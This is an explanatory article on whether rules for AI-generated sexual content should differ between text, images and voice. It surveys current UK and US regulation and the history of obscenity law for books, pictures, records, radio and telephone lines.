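# Should rules on AI-generated sexual content differ between text, images and voice?

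## What does it mean to have different rules for text, images and voice?

Rules on sexual content made by artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on the form of the output as well as on what it shows or describes. Suppose an adult asks an AI system for an explicit scene between two invented adults. The system could produce a short story, a picture, or a recording in which a synthetic voice performs the scene. The request and the characters are the same in each case, and no real person appears. Yet the law or the company that runs the system may allow the story but not the picture, or allow both and require proof of age for only one. OpenAI planned such a split for its chatbot ChatGPT in 2026, with erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. By September the plan had no launch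 date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The form of an output is usually called its modality, which can be text, still image, video or sound, including a synthetic voice. People have long asked whether sexual content should face different rules in books, in photographs and over the telephone. Anyone who designs or regulates a system that can produce the same scene as text, images and voice now faces this question too.

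### How one prompt becomes a story, a picture or a voice

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one modality. Some products instead combine several single-purpose models behind one chat window, and users can seldom tell which kind they are using. Grok, a chatbot from the AI company xAI, offers text chat, voice chat, images and video in a single product, along with a choice of tones that includes "sexual", according to *Grok by xAI*, a review by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image tools.

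A language model generates text by splitting the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculating how likely each possible next token is. It selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the passage is complete. Image generators usually work in one of two ways. Diffusion models start from random visual noise and remove it in many small steps, using a numerical encoding of the prompt to steer each step toward a matching picture. Other systems represent small patches of a picture as tokens and predict those in sequence, much as a language model predicts words. For speech, older systems use a language model to write a script and a separate speech model to speak it in a chosen voice. Newer models predict units of sound directly, so they produce tone and pauses along with the words.

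These details determine where a company can apply a rule. It can block the prompt, train the language model to decline, switch off the image or speech component for certain subjects, or run an automated filter over the finished output. The three versions of the scene are also more closely related than a book, a photograph and a phone call used to be. Many chat products have the language model expand a user's request into a detailed written description before the image is generated, so a written version of the scene can exist inside the system even when the user asked only for a picture. Similarly, the script of a spoken performance contains every word of it.

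### Rules that depend on form, and rules that do not

A modality-specific rule allows or forbids content partly because of its form. For example, Part 5 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires internet services that publish their own pornographic content to use age assurance (age verification or age estimation) so that children cannot normally encounter it. The method must be "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. The Act defines pornographic content as content that one can reasonably assume was produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal, as *Pornography, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the need for further reform* (McGlynn, Woods and Antoniou, 2024) explains. Section 79 exempts anything that "consists only of text" from the duty, and text accompanied by an emoji, or by a GIF that is not itself pornographic, is still exempt. The same section covers content that an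 automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user sees or hears it.

Under Part 5, the story in the request above needs no age check. The picture does, and so does the recording, even if the synthetic voice reads out the exempt story word for word. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator that enforces the Act, describes the duty similarly in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), saying it covers services that publish pornographic "images, video or audio", including through chatbots. Part 5 is a fairly mild modality-specific rule because it bans none of the three versions and only restricts who can reach the picture and the recording. A company that refuses to generate the picture for anyone has adopted a much stronger rule.

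A modality-neutral rule treats the same content alike whatever form it takes. The best-known example in this field is the American test for obscenity, the category of sexual material that US law leaves unprotected as speech. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). The defendant had mass-mailed advertisements for illustrated sex books and a film, and five of the brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. A jury convicted the defendant under California law. The Court used the appeal to settle on a standard that a majority of its members could support, which it had not managed since 1957, and sent the case back. Under the Miller test, a work is obscene only if all three of these conditions hold:

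1. An average person, judging by the present standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, which the Court has since explained as a shameful or morbid one.
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the applicable state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

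The second condition makes the test neutral between media, because it covers works that "depict or describe" sexual conduct, whether in drawings, films or prose. The Court's examples of what a state could forbid included descriptions as well as representations of sexual acts, "actual or simulated". The test would therefore still apply to the scene if the two adults were invented. One of the other conditions would usually protect the scene, for instance if a jury found serious literary value in the story.

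A neutral test can give unequal results. Jurors who apply the same three conditions to a story and a picture of the same scene may well find the picture offensive and the story tolerable, and nothing in the test prevents this. The Court also showed slightly more concern about visual material at one point in the opinion, when it remarked that "films or pictures" shown or sold in public places may not exploit sex and nudity without limit. So prosecutors and juries can treat writing more leniently than pictures even when the law has no separate rule for each.

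The result can also depend on location. The Court let jurors apply the standards of their own community because it thought the country was too big and diverse for a single national standard. *Constitutionality of Sexually Oriented Speech* (Himonas, Alrashoodi et al., 2022), a survey of US law, describes a disagreement between appeals courts over how this works online. The Sixth Circuit used the standards of the place that received the material. The Ninth Circuit held that internet cases need a national standard, since people who post online cannot choose where their audience lives. A company that serves one model to the whole United States faces the same uncertainty about every explicit output, whether text, image or voice.

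### Indecency, abuse material and deepfakes

Indecent content is sexual or excretory material that is offensive but not obscene. The First Amendment protects it, though less firmly than political speech, and US law restricts it mainly in broadcasting. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasters, weighs how explicit the material is, whether it dwells on sexual or excretory matters at length, and whether it panders to, titillates or shocks the audience. Himonas and colleagues point out that the regulator does not have to show that indecent material lacks serious value. A radio station can therefore face a penalty for airing a reading of a text that a bookshop may freely sell.

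Indecency law applies to content because of the channel that carries it, not because of its modality. Its definition covers content that "depicts or describes", as the Miller test does, and it applies to television pictures as well as radio speech. The same recording may be restricted when a station broadcasts it but not when a customer buys it on a disc. A chatbot's reply to a single user is not a broadcast, so the spoken version of the scene would ordinarily fall outside these rules, although rule-makers who want to restrict AI voices could borrow their language for describing offensive sound.

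The law treats child sexual abuse material separately from other sexual content and far more severely. In the United States, prosecutors do not have to prove that photographs and films of real children are obscene under the Miller test. Some countries also count drawings, writing or sound as abuse material. In the UK some non-photographic material, such as cartoons, falls below the criminal threshold, and McGlynn and colleagues cite evidence that social media sites host it. The text exemption in the Online Safety Act concerns age checks on pornography and does not loosen the criminal law on abuse material. The more lenient company policies on erotic writing likewise concern adults.

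A sexual deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered sexual material that presents a real, identifiable person without that person's consent. A sexual scene between two invented adults is not a deepfake in any modality, but it becomes one if the user gives a character the face of a colleague who hasn't consented. Whether the colleague's voice or name would be enough depends on the definition. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes the forbidden material as photos and videos, real or synthetic, that show an identifiable person in an intimate or sexual context without consent. That definition does not cover a cloned voice with no picture or a written story about the colleague, though xAI may well forbid these under other policies. Most readers would probably not notice that the words "images or videos" limit the definition in this way.

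### Who makes the rules

Both kinds of rules come from three layers, and people arguing about "the rules" on AI-generated sexual content can misunderstand each other because they have different layers in mind.

The first is criminal law, which forbids making, possessing or distributing certain material, applies to individuals as well as companies, and carries the threat of prosecution. Examples include American obscenity statutes and several provisions of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act made it an offence to make, adapt or supply "nudification tools", software that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and outlawed pornography that depicts strangulation or suffocation.

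The second layer is the duties that regulators place on services. These bind companies and mostly concern their systems, such as how a service checks users' ages, how quickly it takes material down and what risks it must assess. A breach typically brings a fine. The 2026 Act adds to this layer by requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November, it strengthened its requirements on abuse material with *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

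This layer has gaps because legislators drafted the duties for particular kinds of service. Ofcom has explained that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls this a "legal loophole" in its *Online Safety* guide, and notes that ministers can now amend the Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The Act also created eight new classifications of pornography, by McGlynn and colleagues' count, each with its own legal framework, on top of the existing criminal and broadcasting rules. They judged the result confusing and unnecessarily complex. Further distinctions between text, images and voice could add to that complexity.

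Companies' own policies are the third layer. A company can refuse content that the law permits, and the penalty for a user is a refusal or a closed account. OpenAI's February 2025 changes to its published guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts (Fortune, 2025), and no change in the law prompted them. Company policy can also treat text, images and voice differently in ways that would be hard for a government to copy, at least in the United States. Himonas and colleagues explain that a law restricting speech because of its content must satisfy strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available. A statute that barred adults from sexual pictures short of obscenity, but allowed stories with the same content, would have to pass that test. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so they can adopt or drop the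 same distinction at any time.

Several layers of rules can apply to the same request. If a British user made the opening request, the criminal law would probably not prohibit any of the three versions, provided the scene avoided the forbidden kinds of pornography. The Online Safety Act would then require an age check before the picture or the recording, and the company might still refuse some or all of the versions. A user who receives the story but not the picture may have been stopped by any of these rules, and will not always be able to tell which from the refusal message.

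### Why sexual content is the test case

Other areas of law also distinguish by form. Defamation law in the English tradition, for example, long treated written libel more severely than spoken slander. But legal systems have separated words, pictures and sound most openly when regulating sexual content, with different cases and reasons for each, most of which predate tools that generate images from text. Parliament explicitly separated text from everything else in section 79. American law has divided content more by channel, so Himonas and colleagues discuss broadcasting, cable television, telephone services and the internet separately.

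Separate rules for each medium were workable when novelists, photographers and telephone services were different businesses, and a rule for one rarely affected the others. A company with a multimodal model produces text, images and voice, and a user can switch between them in the same conversation by typing "now draw it" or "read it aloud".

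## Why did the law come to treat sexual writing more leniently than sexual pictures?

English obscenity law began with books. Ormerod and Laird (2018), in *Obscene communication and publication offences*, trace the offence to a 1727 case against the bookseller Edmund Curll and its classic test to *Hicklin* (1868), which concerned pamphlets. The test was whether material tended "to deprave and corrupt" people who were open to immoral influence and might get hold of it. For most of the next century, British and American publishers who printed explicit novels risked prosecution. The law came to treat sexual writing more leniently between the late 1950s and the mid-1980s, as judges reversed convictions, juries acquitted and prosecutors lost interest. Statutes had little to do with the change. Official inquiries in both countries then tried to explain why words deserved gentler treatment, and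 their reasons only partly overlapped.

### An American test that ignored the medium

The US Supreme Court set the formal position in American law in *Kaplan v. California* (1973), decided on the same day as the case that created the Miller test. Kaplan ran the Peek-A-Boo Bookstore, one of about 250 adult bookshops in Los Angeles. In May 1969 an undercover police officer went there after complaints from the public and bought a book that Kaplan recommended. It had a plain cover, no pictures and hardly any plot, and consisted almost entirely of explicit descriptions of sex. The jurors heard the whole book read aloud and convicted Kaplan of a misdemeanour.

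Kaplan argued in part that the First Amendment protected all books absolutely, so the Court had to decide whether words alone could be obscene. By five votes to four, it held that they could. The majority noted that *Roth v. United States* (1957), which held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, had not distinguished between media. It said obscenity could occur in conduct, in pictures, or in written and spoken descriptions. A state could therefore stop the sale of an obscene book even to consenting adults, without conclusive proof that the book did harm. The Court sent the case back for a California court to check the state's law against the new test, rather than upholding Kaplan's conviction outright.

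In the same opinion, however, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that books seem to have a "different and preferred place in our hierarchy of values", and he thought this was right. He said Americans are deeply committed to protecting the communication of ideas, and react differently to restraints on the printed word or speech than to restraints on obscene pictures. But he did not turn this preference into a rule. He added that it depends on the book's content, and he thought books more worrying in one respect, because they pass from hand to hand and can reach young readers long after the first sale.

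A footnote to the opinion is better evidence of how judges had been treating books. In the 16 years since *Roth*, the Court had held books obscene only in *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), and most of the books in that case, perhaps all, were illustrated. The footnote cites 17 other cases, from 1957 to 1971, to show that the Court examined judgments against books strictly and regularly reversed convictions. The Court had last let a conviction over an unillustrated book stand in 1948, when the justices split evenly.

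Several of the 17 cases counted in the footnote were decided on procedural grounds. In *Marcus v. Search Warrant* (1961), for example, the Court objected to how the police had seized the publications. The footnote gives no matching count for photographs and films, and in the late 1960s the Court also overturned many convictions involving pictures. The footnote therefore shows that unillustrated books had come close to immunity in the Supreme Court, but not how much worse pictures fared.

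### From Lady Chatterley to Linda Lovelace

In Britain too, the wording of the law was more neutral than its results. The opening words of the UK Parliament's *Obscene Publications Act, 1959* give its aims as protecting literature and strengthening the law on pornography, but the Act did not separate the two by medium. An "article" under the Act could be something to read or look at, a sound recording or a film, although Parliament left cinema shows and broadcasts to other controls. An article was obscene if, taken as a whole, it tended to deprave and corrupt the people likely to read, see or hear it. Section 4 protected literature by barring a conviction if the defence proved that publication was for the public good, in the interests of science, literature, art or learning, and it allowed expert evidence on the work's merits. A photographer could use the same defence, but it suited books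 best, since a publisher could usually find a critic or a professor to defend a novel.

Penguin Books tested the Act almost immediately by planning a cheap paperback of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel about an affair between an aristocratic woman and a gamekeeper. Since 1928, the book had led to confiscations and convictions in Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States (Maughan, *Lady Chatterley triumphant*, 2012). The trial opened on 20 October 1960, according to Penguin's *The book that changed Britain* (2020), and lasted six days. The defence called 35 witnesses, including the novelist E. M. Forster, while the prosecution called none and relied on the book itself. Jurors were visibly amused when the prosecutor asked whether they would wish their wives and servants to read it, according to Branaghan's history of British book trials, *Dirty Books (6)*. They acquitted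 Penguin unanimously after three hours, and the firm had sold more than two million copies by the end of 1961.

In *Trial of the Century*, Robertson ranks the social and political consequences of the case above those of any other British trial except that of Charles I. Its legal effect was narrower. Juries give no reasons, so nobody could tell whether the jurors thought the novel was harmless or thought it was harmful but worth publishing. Courts also continued to rule against books. In February 1964 a London magistrate took two minutes to condemn *Fanny Hill*, an eighteenth-century erotic novel, and ordered the forfeiture of 170 copies. (Two years later the US Supreme Court reversed a judgment against the same book in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*.) In 1967 a jury convicted the publishers of *Last Exit to Brooklyn*, a brutal novel about life in Brooklyn's slums. The Court of Appeal quashed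 that conviction because the judge had not properly explained the defence's argument that the book would revolt its readers rather than tempt them. As late as 1969 a Bradford bookseller received a two-year prison sentence, later shortened, for publishing a Victorian sexual memoir.

The *Fanny Hill* case exposed a weakness in the Act's protection for literature, because magistrates could order a book's forfeiture without the publisher being able to argue the public-good defence before a jury. Lord Rawlinson recalled in Parliament (Hansard, 1980) that as Solicitor-General he had responded by assuring publishers that the authorities would prosecute literary works in the ordinary way instead of having magistrates seize them. *Obscene Publications*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance to prosecutors in England and Wales, still contains a similar undertaking, which excludes "pulp" magazines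 with no claim to merit. So British practice favoured literature before it favoured text in general.

A jury verdict in January 1976 seemed to free the rest of sexual writing. The book on trial was *Inside Linda Lovelace*, the ghost-written autobiography of an American pornographic film actress, which had no serious literary pretensions. The British edition came out in June 1974 and sold about 38,000 copies by the end of 1975. In August 1975 a retired barrister noticed it in a Brighton bookshop and complained to the Director of Public Prosecutions. Branaghan mentions a suggestion that the authorities' real aim was to keep Lovelace's best-known film out of the country. The prosecution told the jury that the book had no literary or artistic merit, and the judge said that if it was not obscene, it might be hard to imagine a book that was. The jury deliberated for five hours and acquitted.

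Changes in the market had also made writing seem less important. Branaghan describes how cheap colour printing and the more liberal climate after 1959 produced a wave of glossy British magazines, beginning with *Penthouse* in 1965. Unillustrated erotic books looked old-fashioned beside them. By the time of the Lovelace trial, police were struggling to get convictions over much more explicit photographs, so prosecuting text alone must have looked like a poor use of effort.

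### The Williams Committee

In 1977 the Labour government asked a committee under the philosopher Bernard Williams to review obscenity law, and it reported in 1979. Its members, who included a judge, a bishop, a headmistress and a retired chief constable, unanimously proposed to drop the "deprave and corrupt" test and ask instead what harm the material did. The philosopher Richard Wollheim, who reviewed the report for the London Review of Books, counted five kinds of harm in it. Pornography might harm the people who took part in making it, the person who consumed it, the victims of any crime it encouraged, unwilling people who came across it, or society as a whole.

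The committee allowed an outright ban on publications only for what it called participant harm, meaning harm done to people in the making of the material. The ban would cover pictures whose making appeared to have involved sexually exploiting someone under 16 or inflicting actual physical harm. The committee found no convincing proof that pornography led to crime. It thought offence to unwilling viewers justified restrictions, so explicit magazines would move to separate shops with blank fronts and warning notices. Writing would face neither a ban nor restrictions. In a passage that Branaghan quotes, the committee said that the printed word was "neither immediately offensive nor capable of involving the harms we identify", and that it was important for conveying ideas.

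Wollheim found three further considerations behind this exemption. The first was political, since the law was extremely unlikely to be used against the written word again after the Lovelace acquittal. The second was that reading takes some effort, while people can see a picture without meaning to, so pictures can offend passers-by in a way that a page of prose cannot. Finally, the committee thought that pictures had a stronger pull on sexual fantasy because the medium resembles fantasy itself.

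The political point, which Wollheim accepted as an undoubted fact, was weaker than it looked. Hansard's *Obscenity And Film Censorship* (1981) records that when the Commons debated the report, the minister agreed that works with some claim to literary merit had not recently faced proceedings. However, courts still commonly found unillustrated pornographic novelettes, which the police called "readers", obscene, as the Metropolitan Police had confirmed. The committee had apparently generalised from a few famous trials to all writing, and its proposal would have ended enforcement that was still going on.

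The argument that reading takes effort is more persuasive, provided the main concern is what people see by accident. Even then, it doesn't apply to book covers. The minister objected that shops could openly display novelettes with extremely explicit titles, which passers-by would read without effort. A rule on displays could deal with this without restricting the books' contents. The argument is also a weak reply to people who believe that pornography harms its willing audience, because the effort of reading doesn't protect someone who chooses to read.

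Critics attacked the psychological claim most directly. In the Lords debate of January 1980, Lord Wigoder doubted that the written word was less stimulating than a photograph, at least for people capable of sexual fantasy (Hansard, 1980). He was surprised that the committee would let any newsagent sell a sadomasochistic novel with no age limit, and he was unsure whether the exemption covered spoken recordings. The government added that written material might affect people as profoundly as pictures, even if less immediately. After all, the committee itself had stressed the importance of the written word as a means of communication. This is a good objection, because anyone who protects writing for its power to convey ideas will find it hard to argue that sexual writing has little effect on its readers.

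Wollheim had a different doubt. He found the idea that pictures resemble fantasy interesting but incomplete, because a pornographic work also has a hold over people as an object, apart from its content. It can seem to permit, forbid or control their sexuality. His example was a book, the romance that Paolo and Francesca, the lovers in Dante's *Inferno*, were reading when they gave in to their desire. If he was right, writing can have this hold as well as pictures. He thought the matter far too uncertain to have immediate consequences for policy.

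The committee was stricter about film than about any other publication. *Setting the censorship standard* (Petley, 2009) quotes its view that "the aim of treating all the media uniformly is misconceived". Some members had been unprepared for the sadistic films they watched, and the committee's report described film as a uniquely powerful instrument because of its close-ups, fast cutting, special effects and music. It recommended that a public body continue censoring films before release. Petley objects that the committee abandoned its own standard of banning only what was harmful beyond reasonable doubt, and relied instead on caution and common sense. The complaint seems fair, because the committee admitted that it had no conclusive evidence that such films did harm, and the same argument from caution would have supported restrictions on other media too. The resulting scale broadly followed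 how vivid each medium seemed, with text unrestricted, still pictures confined to special shops, and films subject to censorship.

### An exemption in practice

Parliament never enacted the committee's scheme. The new Conservative government had little sympathy for the report, and Petley describes how ministers let it drop. In the 1981 debate the government specifically rejected the exemption for writing. Prosecutors nevertheless continued to treat writing more leniently. The UK Human Rights Blog (2012) quotes an earlier version of the official guidance, which told prosecutors to consider the form of the material because a printed description would have less impact than a film or photograph of the same activity. The current guidance still lists the form of presentation as a factor, based on a ministerial answer from 1997, but no longer states the comparison explicitly.

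Parliament wrote the distinction between words and pictures into some newer offences. The 2008 offence of possessing extreme pornography applies only to images, and so did the 2015 offence of disclosing private sexual material without consent. Neither had an equivalent for words. British law therefore became less neutral between media, as Parliament added offences for pictures alongside a 1959 Act that still covers all media.

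That Act can still reach writing. Prosecutors first used it against written material on the internet when they charged a blogger over a violent sexual story about the members of a pop group, according to Hughes (2009), in *Blogger who wrote about killing Girls Aloud cleared*. They offered no evidence when the trial was due to start in June 2009. Prosecutors succeeded in *R v Gavin Smith* (2012), over typed online conversations about the sexual abuse of children. The Court of Appeal accepted that such text could be obscene even though the conversations were fantasy, and that sending it to one person counted as publication. Ormerod and Laird note the criticism that this extended the offence beyond its original purpose.

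### American commissioners on the printed word

In 1986 the US Attorney General's Commission on Pornography took up the same question. The commission wanted more enforcement of obscenity law and complained that federal prosecutors had done very little in places such as Los Angeles and New York. It nevertheless discussed books with no photographs or drawings separately. Following *Kaplan*, it accepted that such books could be obscene, and it had seen many that met the test, with nothing in them but descriptions of sex and no serious value. Even so, it considered these books the least harmful materials in each category of pornography it had examined.

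They gave two reasons. The first was that when there are no photographs, there are no participants whose treatment during production could be a concern. This applies the Williams Committee's idea of participant harm to text, and it is the clearest difference between the two media. *Inside Linda Lovelace* complicates it a little. Making the book required no camera, but its subject later said that a violent partner had forced her into the career it presented so cheerfully. A text can therefore promote or disguise someone's exploitation without being a record of it.

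The commissioners' second reason was that they thought a message in words alone seems to require more real thought to absorb than the typical pornographic item, and produces less of an almost reflexive reaction. They cited no experiment for this judgement. The Williams Committee also remarked on the effort of reading, but it was concerned with unwilling people, who can avoid a text by not reading it, while the commissioners were describing how willing readers respond.

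They also worried about the effects of prosecution itself. Critics had repeatedly warned them about censorship, and although they dismissed many of these warnings as exaggerated, they found that the vast majority of the incidents behind them involved books without pictures. One local prosecutor had received a complaint about a library book that was not even plausibly obscene. Instead of telling the complainant so, the prosecutor asked for a written justification of the book's literary value. An inquiry like that can make a library cautious even if no charge follows. Lord Wigoder had made a related point in 1980, when he recalled that one English court had found a book obscene and another a few miles away had not.

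The commissioners disagreed about what to do. Some wanted prosecutors never to bring a case over text alone unless it described sexual activity with minors or was aimed at them. They deplored many of the books this rule would protect, but argued that it would hardly hamper law enforcement, since such books were rarely prosecuted. They also argued that a clear rule would remove the threat to serious books and recognise the special place of the written word in any civilisation.

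Other commissioners shared the concern for writing but rejected the rule. They had seen many books devoted to sexual violence and degradation, which they thought had much the same content as the obscene pictures that troubled the commission, and they feared that a blanket exemption would license such books. They wanted to keep the power to prosecute text but use it only with extraordinary caution. Both groups expected very few cases, but they disagreed about whether a power that prosecutors almost never use still does harm by existing. A publisher or librarian who cannot predict what the next prosecutor will do has a reason to want the rule, and the commissioners who opposed it had no good answer to that worry beyond a promise of restraint.

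The commissioners' arguments for leniency applied only to writing for adults about adults. They agreed unanimously that prosecutors should pursue legally obscene text if it targets children or describes sexual activity with them, and they regretted that this was seldom happening. The usual argument that text can be produced without abusing anyone did not change their minds, because they were concerned that such text could encourage people to abuse children. US law on photographs of real children chiefly addresses a different harm, the abuse involved in making them.

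### The separate reasons

The courts and inquiries tended to run their reasons together, but each depends on a different fact. They fall into three groups, according to whether they concern the production of the material, its audience or the risks of enforcement:

1. **Production.** Writing about sex does not require anyone to take part in it. This separates text from photographs and films of real people, though not from drawings.
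2. **Audience.** Reading takes effort, while a person can see an image without choosing to. This matters most where material is on public display.
3. **Audience.** Text demands more thought than a picture and prompts a less reflexive response. This is a claim about willing readers.
4. **Audience.** Pictures resemble sexual fantasy more closely and so have a stronger hold on it. The Williams Committee's critics doubted this from the start.
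5. **Enforcement.** A power to prosecute sexual writing threatens serious literature and the exchange of ideas, because officials and juries will sometimes misjudge a book.
6. **Enforcement.** Prosecutions of writing had largely ended, so an exemption would give up little. This was truer of novels with literary ambitions than of cheap pornographic fiction, at least in Britain.

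## How did the law treat sexual content that is heard?

The British and American inquiries mainly compared words with pictures and covered sound only briefly. Spoken sexual material fits neither category. A recording of an explicit story contains only words, as a book does, but a child who cannot read can follow it, and a person in the next room may hear it without wanting to. American courts addressed the problem piecemeal between 1950 and 1992, in cases about records, radio, telephone lines and rap music.

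### Obscene records

In *United States v. Alpers* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a federal ban on sending obscene material between states covered phonograph records. A trial judge had fined Alpers on two counts for giving an express company packages of records containing obscene stories. The statute listed books, pamphlets, pictures, films, letters and similar items, then added "other matter of indecent character". An appeals court reversed the conviction under a traditional rule that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the items listed. The appeals judges reasoned that records were a different kind of thing because people listen to them, while they look at everything on the list.

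Five justices restored the conviction. Justice Sherman Minton wrote that judges may not use this rule to defeat the obvious purpose of a law. In his view, Congress wanted to keep interstate commerce free of anything that by its nature communicates obscene ideas, whether people see them or hear them. But Congress had amended the law in 1920 to add films, which suggested that it needed to name a new medium in order to ban it. Minton replied that indecent films had alarmed the public at the time and Congress had only wanted to make doubly sure the law covered them.

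Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He argued that a criminal law must tell people clearly what it forbids, and that "matter" can mean almost anything. Congress had applied censorship only to things people could read or see, and he thought courts should not extend it to other things. He also pointed out that after losing in the appeals court, the Justice Department had asked Congress to add records to the statute and had called the existing law's reach "questionable".

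Black had the better argument on fair warning, since even the government doubted that the law covered records. But the dispute was about whether Congress or the courts should extend the ban to records. Alpers had conceded that his records were obscene, so the Court did not have to consider whether hearing an obscene story differs from reading one. The majority in effect adopted the same rule for every medium without discussing sound itself.

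### Carlin on the radio

The Court said much more about sound in a case about a comedy routine. At about two in the afternoon on 30 October 1973, a New York radio station owned by the nonprofit Pacifica Foundation played a 12-minute recording in which the comedian George Carlin listed the words that nobody could say on the public airwaves and repeated them in many combinations. The routine was part of a programme about attitudes to language, and the station had warned listeners that some might find it offensive.

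One man complained to the Federal Communications Commission that he had heard the routine while driving with his "young son". He said he could perhaps understand selling the record for private use, but not broadcasting it. Samaha (2010), in *The Story of FCC v. Pacifica Foundation*, found that the man sat on the national planning board of Morality in Media, a group that campaigned against pornography, and that his son was fifteen. The commission held that the broadcast was indecent because it contained patently offensive language about sex and excretion at an hour when children were likely to be listening. It imposed no penalty but placed its order in the station's licence file.

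In *Federal Communications Commission v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. Nobody argued that the routine was obscene, but Justice John Paul Stevens gave two reasons for letting the commission restrict protected speech on the air.

Stevens's first reason was that broadcasts intrude on the home, where people have the strongest claim to be left alone. Listeners constantly tune in and out, so a warning at the start will not reach all of them. He rejected the reply that an offended listener can turn the radio off, comparing it to telling the victim of an assault to run away after the first blow. He added that hanging up on an indecent phone call does not undo the harm.

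The second reason was that a broadcast can reach children who are too young to read. Stevens compared it with *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the Court protected a man who wore a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the military draft. A first grader might not have understood the written slogan, Stevens wrote, but Pacifica's broadcast "could have enlarged a child's vocabulary in an instant". Bookshops and cinemas can also turn children away while still admitting adults, but a radio station cannot choose who listens.

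The literacy argument does distinguish print from speech, because a page keeps out children who cannot read it. But it does not distinguish speech from pictures, which young children can also understand. It also fitted the facts badly, since the fifteen-year-old who heard the routine could have read it as easily. Samaha notes that the commission collected no evidence about children's listening habits on October afternoons. Stevens himself wrote fifteen years later that the result might have been different if the station had simply argued that there was too little evidence that its audience was offended.

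Justice William Brennan rejected the intrusion argument in his dissent, writing that people who switch on a radio have chosen to join a public conversation and can leave it by switching the radio off. He thought a moment's discomfort was worth accepting so that other adults could hear what they wanted to hear. This is persuasive for an adult who tunes in by accident, but it does little to answer a parent whose child has already heard the words.

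Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, thought the ruling restricted adults very little. They could still buy the record, go to Carlin's shows or read the transcript printed with the Court's opinion, and the station might even be able to play the routine late in the evening. Brennan answered that some listeners could not afford records or tickets, and that a broadcast might not convey the same message as a record or live show. The commission had also distinguished broadcasting from print in 1960, when it said that broadcasting the sexual passages of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* could raise legal questions whether or not the book itself was obscene.

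Congress later tried to ban indecent broadcasts at all hours. The FCC (1990) defended the ban, offering to let accused stations prove that no children had been in the local audience when a programme aired. A federal appeals court struck the ban down, and after further litigation it allowed stations to broadcast indecent material from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

### Telephone sex lines

During the 1980s, companies sold recorded sexual messages over the telephone. Callers to one of them, Sable Communications of California, paid a fee to listen, according to *American Constitutionalism* by Gillman, Graber and Whittington. The Federal Communications Commission had developed ways for companies to keep out minors, including credit card payment, access codes and scrambled messages. A company that used them had a defence against prosecution, according to *Dial Porn*, an encyclopedia entry. In 1988 Congress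 went further and banned obscene and indecent commercial telephone messages to anyone, including adults.

Sable challenged the ban on obscene and indecent phone messages. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban on obscene messages but struck down the ban on indecent ones, because adults have a right to hear them. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Sable Communications of Cal. Inc. v. FCC*, the Court distinguished the phone messages from the Carlin broadcast because a caller has to do something to hear them, so there is no captive audience. Congress had also not found that credit cards or access codes failed to keep children out.

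Stevens's 1978 remark about the indecent phone call fits this result. Someone who answers an obscene call and someone who dials a sex line might hear the same words, but only the second person placed the call. The concern about children too young to read still applied to some extent, since they could understand a sex line's message. It was not enough to justify a ban, because the seller of a telephone message, unlike a radio station, can check who is calling.

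### The 2 Live Crew album

In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew released *As Nasty As They Wanna Be*, which sold about 1.7 million copies. In February 1990, a sheriff's deputy in Broward County, Florida, bought a cassette, had six of its eighteen songs transcribed, and persuaded a county judge to find probable cause that the album was obscene. Deputies took the judge's order to between 15 and 20 record shops and warned the managers that further sales would lead to arrests. Within days, no shop in the county was selling the album.

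The group sued. In *Skyywalker Records, Inc. v. Navarro* (1990), Judge Jose Gonzalez of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that the sheriff's office had violated the Constitution by suppressing the album before a proper hearing. He also ruled that the album was obscene.

Gonzalez treated the album partly as text and partly as sound. *Kaplan* had established that words alone can be obscene, and he extended it to lyrics by arguing that a transcript would carry much the same message as the recording. But he found the album patently offensive partly because people hear it. He wrote that music can intrude on unwilling listeners more than a book, magazine or videotape can, because someone must play it to experience it. He considered people on a beach or waiting at a traffic light a captive audience, and said the law does not oblige them to wear earplugs.

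The fact that music must be played, and so can be overheard in public, is a weak reason for banning an album. Videotapes must be played too, and many people listen to music at home or through headphones. A rule against playing explicit songs loudly in public would protect people on a beach without stopping anyone from buying the record.

Two days after the ruling, police arrested a Fort Lauderdale shop owner for selling the album, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Man Arrested for Selling 2 Live Crew Album* (1990). Prosecutors also charged members of the group over a nightclub concert that included four of the album's songs. A jury acquitted them that October, and one juror said her strongest impression was that the case was political, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jurors Acquit 2 Live Crew in Obscenity Case*.

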